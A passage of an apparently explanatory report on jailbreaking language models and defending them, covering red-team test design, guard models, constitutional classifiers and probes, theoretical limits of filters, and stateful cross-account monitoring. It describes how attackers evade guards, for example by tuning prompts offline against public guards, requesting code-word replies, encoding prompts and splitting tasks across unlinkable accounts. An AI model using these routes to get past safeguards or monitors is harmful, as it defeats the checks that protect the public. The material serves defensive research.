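The *AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, comes closer to testing preparation without feedback. It classes an attack as static if nobody searches for it by trying prompts on the target and adapting to the results. The testers built jailbreaks out of 67 known techniques, either at random or under the guidance of experts, and counted one as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous fields. These are the results from July 2026:

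| Target | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided ones |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

The experts had not tailored their combinations to any particular model. Their advantage shows how much skill in preparation can matter when the safeguards are weak. That skill made no difference against the two stronger targets, but FAR.AI says that passing its test doesn't guarantee security. Some of the techniques alter the system prompt or invent earlier turns of the conversation, which a person in an ordinary chat window can't do.

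A red team needs at least two kinds of test. The first is a fixed set of attacks, which is easy to repeat and shows whether a new version of the model has become worse at resisting them. The second is a set of attacks that people prepare against the specific system, which is necessary to find out what a prepared attacker can do.

### A specification for the test

The first thing to settle is which attacker the team is playing. "Black-box and single-turn" covers three different ones, and each needs its own rules:

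| | Blind | Few submissions | Many submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions per goal | 1 | 2 to 20 | Dozens to thousands |
| Use of the target's replies | None | Allowed | Allowed |
| Result to report | Average success rate of prompts fixed in advance | Goals achieved within the budget | Goals achieved, plotted against submissions |

One exercise can cover the blind, small-budget and large-budget cases in order. The team prepares offline and hands over its final prompts before anyone sends them, so no reply can influence them. The provider runs those prompts to get the blind result. The team then sees the replies and continues with a small budget, followed by a large one. Only people who haven't worked with the target should prepare for the first stage, because those who have know things a blind attacker wouldn't.

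To estimate a blind prompt's chance of success, the provider has to send it many times, even though the attacker would send it only once. These repeats should come from separate accounts or bypass account checks, since earlier copies could otherwise get later ones blocked. In the other two stages, account checks and monitoring should be on, because the attacker would face them too.

#### What the team may use

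The rules should name the best surrogates that an outsider could obtain, along with embedding models and public guard models. If the provider uses a public guard, the team should get the same one and know its version and settings, because a real attacker might have guessed them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example of how a developer could argue that its safeguards are adequate, says that a red team should have at least the means that the developer expects of novice misusers. For this attacker, those means include time, so two afternoons are not enough for a team that represents an attacker with three weeks.

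The safety case also plots the number of harmful requests each team member fulfils against the time spent. The curve shows whether success had levelled off or was still rising when the test ended. The report should state offline computing separately from submissions, because the provider can limit only the submissions.

#### How much a clean result proves

If every attempt fails, the provider needs to know how strongly that supports a low success rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) treats this as a choice between two hypotheses, for example that 1% of attempts succeed or that only 0.5% do. If each prompt is an independent trial, 138 failures in a row halve the odds of the higher rate, and 458 reduce them to a tenth. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the tenfold reduction takes about 4,600 failures. Prompts that share a disguise are not independent, so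 several hundred rewordings of one idea provide much less evidence than several hundred different ideas.

The quality of the attack also matters. Suppose a campaign would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. By Kaur's method, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value. If the campaign would instead break 85% of safe systems, a failure cuts the odds by only a third. The team can check its ability by running the same prompts on a weaker version of the target, such as one without its guard model. If the prompts fail there as well, their failure on the full system is poor evidence that it is safe.

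#### Judging, uplift and false refusals

Automated judges can sort the replies, but people should check every apparent success that matters and a random sample of the failures, because a judge can also miss real successes. For tasks such as writing exploits, they should test whether the result works. The team should also try the same goals on its best local model, with the refusals removed, and report how much the target adds beyond that model.

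A provider could pass all of these tests by refusing everything. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore asks developers to report how often their safeguards block harmless prompts. Niloy and Rahaman found that adding a safety reminder to the system prompt cut the attack success rate by 40 percentage points on each of two models, but they didn't measure how many harmless requests it blocked. They tested three other defences on only ten harmless prompts. A defence could let all ten through and still block about a quarter of harmless requests.

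Public test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The team should also disguise harmless requests the same way it disguises harmful ones. If the target refuses those too, it is probably reacting to the form of the prompt. This reaction is one possible explanation for the negative gaps in the MLCommons benchmark.

#### Repeating and publishing the test

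GovAI recommends a separate report for each major way a company offers its model, because the safeguards may differ. The AI Security Institute advises developers to have outsiders gather or assess the evidence, and to repeat the assessment regularly because people keep finding new jailbreaks. For this attacker, the release of a much better open-weight model is another reason to repeat the assessment, even if the target hasn't changed, because it gives him a better surrogate and may reduce the uplift he gets from the target.

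The team and the provider should agree before the test on what they can publish. Publishing the budgets, surrogates, success rates and judge's errors lets others interpret the result without helping them reproduce the attack. The prompts and the harmful replies should stay private. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) would similarly let researchers describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the problem or a set period has passed, and tell governments and other affected developers sooner.

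Existing agreements are often stricter. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, these programmes forbid participants to disclose their findings without permission, even after a fix. It is also unclear whether participants may warn other companies whose models are vulnerable to the same prompt. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 allows this and requires no confidentiality agreement. Other companies may not respond substantively to reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

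## Which defences stop a prepared prompt?

A provider can put several layers of defence between the attacker's message and a harmful reply. An input guard screens the prompt, a modification step rewords it or adds to it, the model itself may refuse because of its training, and an output guard screens the reply before the user sees it. In CASCADE, Luo and Han tested 15 defences, alone and in combination, from every layer except the model's own training.

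They picked five attacks that had worked well on undefended models and measured how far each defence reduced their success on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Their main figure is an average over the attacks:

cut = average of (success rate before − success rate after) / success rate before.

If one attack's success rate falls from 90% to 45% and another's falls from 20% to 0%, the average relative reduction is 75%, even though the first attack still works nearly half the time.

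They also measured usefulness, by how often a judge model preferred a system's answers to ordinary requests over those of a reference model. For each layer, they kept the four single defences that did the least damage to usefulness:

| Layer | Defence | Cut in attack success | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input guard | Perplexity filter | 19.2% | −8.9% |
| Input guard | Prompt Guard | 54.0% | −0.8% |
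| Input guard | OSS, a guard with 20 billion parameters | 70.1% | −6.7% |
| Input guard | WildGuard | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Input modification | Examples of refusals | 12.1% | −1.5% |
| Input modification | Safety reminder | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| Input modification | Two kinds of machine-tuned text | 2.1% and 2.2% | −7.1% and −16.3% |
| Output guard | XGuard | 15.8% | −7.4% |
| Output guard | Llama Guard | 67.0% | −4.1% |
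| Output guard | GuardReasoner | 67.2% | −8.3% |
| Output guard | WildGuard | 70.8% | −6.8% |

### Screening the prompt

The weakest input guard is the perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable. It can catch strings of nonsense but is unlikely to stop the man with the phishing emails, who writes ordinary prose. Prompt Guard has only 86 million parameters, yet it cut attack success by more than half with almost no loss of usefulness for ordinary users. Running all four input guards and rejecting any prompt that at least one flagged cut attack success by 95.4%, but also reduced usefulness by 11.5%.

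Input guards have to predict from the prompt alone how the target model would respond, which is hard when the attacker has spent weeks making the prompt look harmless.

### Letting a small model answer first

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* proposes that defenders use transfer to get around this handicap. If a prompt that breaks a large model often breaks small ones too, the provider can run each prompt on a small model first and check the output.

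In the main tests, a tiny model with 125 or 135 million parameters writes 20 draft replies to each prompt. Llama Guard 2 then reads every draft together with the prompt. If it marks at least four of the 20 drafts as unsafe (more than 15%), the system refuses and the large model never receives the prompt. The drafts are badly written, but this doesn't matter because the user never sees them.

Harmless prompts almost never led the small models to write anything unsafe, so even a few unsafe drafts are strong evidence of an attack. But some attack prompts produced no unsafe drafts, and this method can't catch those.

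Compared with Llama Guard 2 reading only the prompt, the method reduced the share of attacks that got through by 32.4% on average. The reduction was 57% for GCG's nonsense strings but only 7.7% for AutoDAN, which writes more natural prompts. GCG's prompts also transferred better, working up to 88% of the time on some of the small models, while AutoDAN's worked at most 53% of the time and usually less than 20%. A carefully worded prompt is more like AutoDAN's, so the method would probably reduce this attacker's success by less than the average.

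The method also beat Llama Guard 2 applied to the large model's actual reply, by 17.4% on average, but the results varied widely and the advantage was consistent only for Llama 3 70B. Its clearest benefit is speed. It rejected an attack in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, whereas waiting for the large model's full reply took up to 8.8 seconds with Phi-3 and more than 334 seconds with Qwen 1.5.

It accepted 98% of harmless prompts, as did Llama Guard 2 when given only the prompt. Refusing one ordinary request in 50 would still annoy the customers of a large commercial service.

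The paper discusses attackers who know about the safeguard but doesn't test any. It argues that they would struggle to tune a string that works on the large model and fails on the small one, because the two models divide text into different tokens. This is reasonable for tuned strings, but it doesn't cover an attacker who writes in prose. He needs a prompt that the large model can follow and the small one can't, and the findings on small surrogates suggest that some prompts meet this requirement just by being complicated. The draft models and the guard are also public, so he could run the whole safeguard offline and keep only the prompts that pass.

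### Changing the prompt

The defences that add text to the prompt reduced attack success much less than the guards did. A reminder to behave safely cut success by 18.1%, and examples of refusals cut it by 12.1%. Using both cut it by 30.5% when the examples came first and by 21.9% when the reminder came first.

Two other defences add text that a program has tuned to make the model refuse. They barely affected these attacks, and one of them lowered usefulness by 16.3%, the largest loss for any single defence in the table.

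Niloy and Rahaman's safety reminder worked far better. The benefit evidently depends a lot on the model and the attack, so a provider should measure it on its own system.

### The model's own training

Luo and Han left out safety training because it usually requires access to the weights and a lot of computing power, which most companies that build on someone else's model don't have. But well-known personas fail against newer models, which suggests that training helps against familiar tricks. Outsiders who test a commercial system usually see only the combined effect of its training and its guards, so they can't easily tell how much each contributes.

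Training may not be enough. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) cites one study which found that a common training method teaches a model to avoid toxic material without removing what it has learned. It also cites another study's argument that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. If so, a prompt that prevents a refusal in the opening words may get the rest of the answer too.

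Training the target to refuse has one advantage over a public guard model. An attacker who prepares offline can download the guard, but he can't download the target, so he can only guess how its refusals differ from his surrogate's.

### Screening the reply and combining the layers

Output guards check the target's response. Llama Guard reduced attack success by 67.0% and usefulness by only 4.1%. Adding WildGuard reduced attack success by 83.7% in total, and running all four output guards reduced it by 87.6%, only slightly more.

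Luo and Han recommend one combination of defences for security, one for usefulness and one for systems with little memory. The last two columns come from a later check on two newer models:

| Combination | Cut in attack success | Change in usefulness | Added delay | Cut on GPT-5.4-mini | Cut on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards, a safety reminder and three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds | 100.0% | 96.3% |
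| Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds | 92.3% | 96.1% |
| Two small input guards | 86.7% | −9.6% | None | 90.4% | 84.8% |

The first combination is much stronger than the defence in Hossain and colleagues' threat model, which has only refusal training and lightweight classifiers. But its guards have 43 billion parameters in total, six times as many as those in the last combination.

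Layers work best when they miss different prompts. In the second combination, the input guards alone leave 17.7% of attack success and the output guards alone leave 16.3%. If their misses were unrelated, about 3% would survive both, but 5.4% did. The calculation is rough because the figures are averages over five attacks, but it suggests that prompts that get past one layer are more likely than others to get past the next.

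The check on newer models used 200 harmful goals, few of which had appeared in the earlier tests, so the defences work beyond the models used to choose them. Their effect on ordinary users is less clear. The strongest combination hardly changed the usefulness score on either newer model, but it rejected about 8% of 250 harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous, while the two models without defences rejected none. The smallest combination rejected only 1.2% of these prompts but lowered the usefulness score by 6.3% on one model and 10.1% on the other.

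The study's main weakness is that Luo and Han did not adapt the attacks to the defences. They selected attacks that worked on undefended models, partly because choosing attacks to suit particular defences could look like cherry-picking and testing every pairing would take too many resources. Someone who prepares for this system could do better, because Prompt Guard, Llama Guard and WildGuard are all public and he can screen his drafts with them. Nasr and colleagues' adapted attacks beat most of the defences they were tested against, although those attacks used feedback that a blind attacker lacks. The 97.4% therefore applies to people who use attacks that were not adapted to these defences, and would probably be lower for someone who had spent three weeks preparing for these guards.

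### Judging the prompt and the reply together

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples generated from a constitution, a written set of rules about what to allow and what to block. The first published system, from 2025, had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. It refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased computation by 23%.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material so that the first classifier missed it, or have the model reply in code words so that the second classifier did not flag the reply. These kinds of attack caused the losses on Claude Opus 4.

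One defence is an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the reply alongside it, in small batches, as the model writes. A request scattered through the prompt often becomes recognisable once the model starts to piece it together. Code words are also easier to spot beside the prompt that introduced them. To get past this classifier, the attacker needs a reply that contains the information he wants but looks innocent even when read alongside his prompt.

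Anthropic paid outside testers to attack several versions, with rewards of up to $35,000. Each attack had to work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A serious failure meant that an attack got at least six of the questions answered in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier.

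That is about half the rate, but at the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced only about four failures, so finding two could easily be luck. The time testers needed also suggests an improvement. They found four attacks on the older design that worked on all eight questions, taking an average of 27 hours each. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

#### Making it cheap enough to use

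The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older design. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one checks all traffic and sends about 10% of it to the larger one, and only the larger one can refuse. Many false alarms are therefore acceptable at the first stage, because a false alarm there uses some extra computing but doesn't block anyone.

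Testers in the reward programme found five serious failures in this two-stage system but no universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, but needed substantial effort and automated tools. A reward programme can therefore miss attacks that more skilled people would find.

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that reads the target's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. If a is the list of activations at some point in the reply, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

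σ(w · a + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The target computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. In the paper's example, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

The training labels cover whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and a naive probe would learn to flag those too. The developers therefore gave most weight in training to the parts of an exchange that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it.

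The probe watches every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, which works well because the two tend to make different mistakes. This is how the four designs compare:

| Design | Serious failures | Queries by testers | Running cost, older design = 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
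| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they found only four attacks on the older design that answered all eight questions. At that rate, the 198,000 queries made to the final system would have produced only about one. The evidence is much stronger for the fall in computing cost and for the low refusal rate, which Anthropic measured at one query in 2,000 over a month of real traffic.

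The attacker can't practise against the probe as he can against a public guard, because computing its score requires the target's own activations. The tests don't measure this advantage. The testers could also send many queries and learn from the results, so an attacker who can't should do worse than they did.

These classifiers only cover weapons of mass destruction, but the attacker Hossain and colleagues describe wants help with cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are probably harder to screen for, because security professionals routinely ask about exploits and malware for good reasons, so the same method might block more legitimate work or let more attacks through.

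### Why no filter can be perfect

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) tried to prove in *LLM Censorship* that filters have limits that better engineering can't remove. They begin with Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it behaves in some specified way. A filter that had to recognise all malware by its behaviour would face this problem. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and produce replies of limited length.

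Their second argument does cover replies of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that the filter sees only the reply. For any harmful text and any harmless text, some code turns the first into the second, so a reply that looks like a cake recipe could be a coded recipe for a poison. The filter must therefore either block every reply, since any of them could be a harmful message in a code the user might know, or allow every reply.

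This proof assumes more than real attackers have. The model must apply the code without mistakes, and the attacker must choose a code that turns an answer he hasn't yet seen into harmless-looking text. He also has to tell the model in the prompt which code to use. Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result doesn't cover filters that consider both the prompt and the reply, as the exchange classifier does. They point out that such a filter could still miss someone who builds a harmful answer out of several harmless replies, because no single exchange would look wrong. They didn't consider methods that read a model's internal representations, as the probe does.

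*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) works out exactly when a perfect guard is possible. If a model can produce any text of any length, a perfect guard exists only if some algorithm can decide whether each text breaks the rules. If replies have a maximum length, there are finitely many, so the guard could in principle check each reply against a complete list of forbidden ones. Nobody could write that list, but because it exists in principle, the general proof doesn't rule out a perfect guard for a real chatbot.

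### Can a cheap filter protect an expensive model?

A more practical difficulty is that guards are usually much smaller than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved that this gap can make a guard fail, and *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) gives a revised version of the result. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

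The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of locking a message so that opening it takes a set amount of work. Its creator chooses two large prime numbers p and q, multiplies them to get n, and picks a starting number r. The key to the message is

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder left by n after squaring r again and again, t times in all. Anyone who doesn't know p and q has to do the squarings one after another, and more computers don't help. The creator has a shortcut. He first reduces the exponent to

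e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1),

and then computes r^e mod n, which takes only a few thousand steps for numbers of the usual size. He can therefore lock a message quickly, while the model needs a long time to open it and a faster filter runs out of time.

Next, the attacker has to hide the puzzle. A language model uses random numbers to choose each word. He replaces those numbers with his locked message. Because the message looks just as random, the model writes an ordinary request, perhaps for a poem. The target in the proof can recover the numbers from the words, solve the puzzle and follow the message inside. The filter can't catch the prompt because distinguishing the locked message from random numbers would take more time than it has.

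The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the filter lets most harmless prompts through, since a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack.

A much larger limitation is that the target in the proof is built to look for hidden puzzles and obey them, which Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. They reply that other contrived weaknesses have led to real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. In the later version, they add that an outside body may need a filter that works for any model, and a single exception is enough to show that a filter doesn't. This is a good argument about outside regulators, but it is less persuasive about a provider protecting its own model, because the provider's filter has to work only for that model.

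The theorem covered in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) shows that some models can't be protected by a filter that uses little compute. It doesn't show that any chatbot now on sale is one of them. The article describes the result more broadly, as holding for any filter and any future technology. The man with the phishing emails can't use the proof, because his target responds to the meaning of his words and not to the random numbers used to generate them.

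The idea carries over to real systems in a cruder form. Ball and colleagues took about 1,100 known jailbreak prompts, 34% of which got past Llama Guard 2. When they encoded the prompts so that a model had to decode them, between 66% and 88% got past. For an attack to succeed, the target model must also decode the request and answer it. Ball and colleagues give only two examples of this working on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

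#### Ways to narrow the gap

One reply to the theorem is to screen the output. Ball and colleagues have a second theorem, in which even a filter with more computing power than the model fails, but it concerns outputs whose harm nobody can recognise quickly. They agree that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Many of the outputs this attacker wants are fairly easy to recognise when written in plain language. If he asks for an encoded answer, an exchange classifier can at least read his instructions.

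A provider can also use more computing power for safety. The theorem applies only to filters that are much faster than the model, so it does not cover a guard of similar power. Running such a guard on every request might double the computing required, so the two-stage designs send it only suspicious traffic. A well-disguised prompt may never look suspicious enough to reach the second stage.

Giving the target more time to reason may also help. According to research summarised in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025), this makes reasoning models more robust to many kinds of attack, but mainly when their training already covers the inputs. It can fail if the attacker gets the model to reason less or about something else, or if the rules are ambiguous.

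Probes avoid part of the problem because they use computation the target has already done. In the proof, the target has to open the hidden message before it can obey it, so a monitor with access to the target's internal workings might detect the message. Ball and colleagues' conclusion is about filters outside the model, which is why they argue that auditors should have access to the weights.

The remaining option is to accept some failures and state how many. Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy name the error rate it tolerates, the kind of use it covers and the adversary it has in mind. The adversary matters because a guard can be almost perfect on ordinary traffic and still fail against someone who has prepared. If a share α of all uses comes from attackers, each succeeds with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least

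α × σ × λ.

If one use in a million is an attack, 10% of attacks succeed and each success does $10 million of damage, the expected loss is at least $1 per use, however rarely the guard makes mistakes with legitimate users.

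## What should a defender keep secret, change or watch?

The provider can't see the attacker's three weeks of drafting, but it can greatly affect how much he gains from them. It decides whether to rely on a guard that anyone can download, how much its refusals reveal, how long its safeguards stay the same, and whether to compare messages across customers.

### Secret designs and secret weights

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. An army can replace a key quickly, but a new design may take years. Providers have the same reason not to depend on a secret design, which can become known when employees change jobs, researchers publish papers or attackers guess well.

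A guard model's weights are the closest thing it has to a secret key. Keys are random, so knowing one doesn't help an attacker find another. But two guards trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes, so an attacker can learn something about a private guard by practising on a public one, though less than he would from an exact copy. A provider can follow Kerckhoffs's principle by testing its defences against people who know the design, while keeping the weights secret.

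*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) recommends guards that differ meaningfully from anything an attacker can practise on. The provider could train its guard on private data or start from an unpublished model. It should also avoid releasing a similar model, whether as a download or as a separate moderation service. A company that runs Llama Guard unchanged has none of this protection, because attackers can download the same model.

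Training a guard on a defender's own traffic may also make it more accurate. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) set several detectors to flag 1% of harmless prompts. At that setting, Meta's Prompt Guard missed 13.1% of jailbreaks, while their own detector, trained on a month of labelled prompts, missed 2.0%. Their detector had an advantage, because its training prompts came from the same sources as the test prompts.

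Some defences can use a secret that is more like a real key. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, built a system that detects when someone sends an image classifier many similar pictures. Such systems use a shortcut because comparing pictures thoroughly takes too long, and Lee and colleagues showed that an attacker can fool a predictable shortcut. Their own shortcut depends on random values that the defender keeps hidden, so knowing the method is not enough to fool it.

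### What a reply gives away

An attacker who knows which safeguard stopped him can work on the safeguards one at a time. McKenzie and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's API disclosed which component had blocked a request, and that people could infer the same about GPT-5 by comparing successive queries. Their attack on a set of open models and guards succeeded on 71% of goals when they could tell which component had blocked them, and on 33% when they prepared on a stand-in system instead. Even the 33% overstates how well a blind attacker would do, because they used some tests on the target's components to choose what to send.

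They advise providers to make all refusals look alike, for example by having the target model write the refusal even when a guard made the decision. Response times can also reveal that a guard made the decision, so they suggest running every check even after an early one has flagged the request. The extra checks use computing power on requests the system will refuse anyway. Identical refusals also give an honest user who triggers a false alarm less explanation of what went wrong.

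Exposed scores leak more, as Kaneko and Baldwin showed for word probabilities by counting queries. Lee and colleagues note that a provider can round its scores or add noise to them. Withholding a guard's scores altogether defeats most older automated attacks, according to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*.

These precautions make no difference to the blind attacker.

### When a working prompt spreads

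Secrecy also stops helping once somebody has found a prompt that works, because other people can copy it without knowing anything about the guard. From early 2023 until 2024, the website JailbreakChat collected reusable prompts with a blank for the harmful request, and visitors voted for the ones that worked. Piet and colleagues reconstructed the votes from archived copies of the site and found 76 different single-turn prompts, several of which became popular one after another.

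A public list helps the provider too, since its staff can read it.

### Retraining on new attacks

Piet and colleagues used those votes to study how quickly a detector goes out of date. They combined about 3,900 jailbreak prompts with 19,650 harmless ones, all dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

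They then retrained the detector every week on the new prompts, using its own labels of harmful or harmless. With false alarms held at 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. Having people label all the prompts gave no better result.

The figures probably overstate how well the method works. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks reused prompts from the website's set of 76 with different harmful requests, so a detector that had learned one template would see it repeatedly. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, and they left out prompts written for a single purpose, such as those written by the man with the phishing emails.

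Self-labelling can also reinforce mistakes, because a detector that takes a new kind of attack for a harmless prompt is then retrained to do so again. Piet and colleagues designed a second check for prompts that have already produced a harmful reply. It replaces the harmful request with each of ten others from different categories and runs the resulting prompts on a small model. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, the original prompt is probably a reusable jailbreak. This check missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, but it caught some unfamiliar attacks that the retrained detector had missed. It wouldn't recognise a jailbreak that works for only one request.

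### Patching from a single example

A provider may not need to see an attack many times before responding to it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) built a defence starting from one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. They used a language model to write up to 1,000 imitations of each kind, then retrained Llama Guard 2 on the imitations and harmless prompts.

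On average across three target models, this cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and that of variants the guard had not seen by 93.6%. Across both tests, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the guard learned only from the original examples and about 1.3% of the time with the full set of imitations. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. Filters that looked for fixed patterns of text also did well on the original kinds of attack, but they lost more of their effect on the variants.

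The variants did not come from people trying to beat the new guard, so a determined attacker might get past it more often. The method also depends on the provider discovering a successful jailbreak soon after it happens. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid patching may be inadequate when a single reply can do serious harm. Rapid patching works best when misuse takes many exchanges, or when people try a new jailbreak on something trivial before using it for something dangerous.

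### Does an update make preparation stale?

An update can stop a prompt that worked the day before. Suppose the provider retrains its guard every week and each new version has a 30% chance of blocking a particular working prompt. After three weeks, the prompt has a 34% chance of still working. An attacker who studied the target by sending it submissions loses some of what he learned, and one who had an exact copy of the guard now has an old version.

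Updating the target has a less certain effect on the blind attacker. He never tuned his drafts to the old version, so an update hurts him only if it happens to defend against his disguise or makes the target less like his surrogate. An update could also accidentally help him by reopening an old weakness. To guard against this, OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra against the jailbreaks that testers found in earlier rounds.

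### How stateful monitoring works

Stateful monitoring began with image classifiers, where an attacker may send thousands of slightly different pictures to find one the classifier mislabels. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design. The defender stores recent queries, reduces each new one to a set of features and compares it with the stored ones. If the similarity passes a threshold, the defender rejects the query or bans the account.

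A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent people who happen to send similar things. Hooda and colleagues prove a limit in a simplified case, where the system sorts queries into small boxes and flags any two that land in the same one. Let F be the false alarm rate and m the chance that an attacker's alteration moves his query into a different box. The detection rate D for the altered query then satisfies

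D ≤ 1 − m(1 − F).

If m is 40% and F is 10%, the system can catch at most 64% of altered queries. Reducing F to 1% lowers the maximum to about 60%. The attacker's alterations matter more, because also raising m to 80% would cut the maximum to about 21%. Experiments on up to a million images showed the same conflict between detection and false alarms at every threshold.

Similar queries are often innocent. Lee and colleagues give the example of a security camera that sends one nearly identical picture after another. A business that puts thousands of customer letters into the same prompt would likewise send a chatbot many similar queries. Lee and colleagues' system therefore also checks whether each result seems to have influenced the next query, as it does when someone is searching for a weakness. On mixed traffic, the system had a false alarm rate of 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier system.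 The check has no such influence to detect when an attacker fixes his prompts in advance.

### A monitor that looks across accounts

Language models need a different measure of similarity, because two messages can serve the same plan without sharing many words. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for people who divide a hacking task among several accounts. It handles each request in four steps:

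1. An ordinary monitor scores the request for suspicion.
2. An embedding model turns it into a point, and the system adds it to the cluster of earlier requests with the nearest centre, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
3. The cluster keeps its most suspicious entries, whichever accounts they came from.
4. If the new request is suspicious enough, or the cluster has gathered enough evidence from different sessions, a language model reads the request alongside the related ones and decides whether to block it.

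Comparing a request with cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every stored conversation. The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

The researchers hid attacks in harmless traffic from coding assistants and web agents. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor blocked any part of it:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations affected |
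|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |

Looking across accounts clearly helps, but only moderately, and the false alarms would be a serious problem on a large service. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a false alarm rate of 1.47% would mean blocking something in about 147 innocent conversations for each harmful one.

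Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs, and could see the suspicion scores and the clusters. They found that changing vocabulary could scatter one attack across several neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous requests stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to address both faults. The monitor caught 82% of the sessions in which red-teamers tried to deceive it with fake approvals.

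Brown and colleagues' defense also caught ordinary jailbreaks, though they had not designed it to. People developing a jailbreak reused variants of it when they switched accounts, so the evidence accumulated. An attacker who prepares offline develops variants where the provider can't collect them.

The case for this kind of monitoring got stronger in February 2026, when UK AISI ran an automated attack on deployed classifiers. The attack raised so many flags that it would probably have got an ordinary account banned, and UK AISI advised providers to monitor traffic in batches.

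### When nobody can link the accounts

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied a harder case, in which the attacker splits a task, sends the parts from accounts that the provider can't connect and combines the answers elsewhere. Innocent users ask for exactly the same parts.

Suppose first that the attacker gets one attempt at each part and that nothing about his accounts distinguishes him from those users. The provider can stop a task by blocking one of its parts, but it must then block everyone else who asks for that part. If it is willing to block B innocent requests, and stopping every task would require blocking D of them, the lowest attack success rate it can guarantee is

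1 − B / D,

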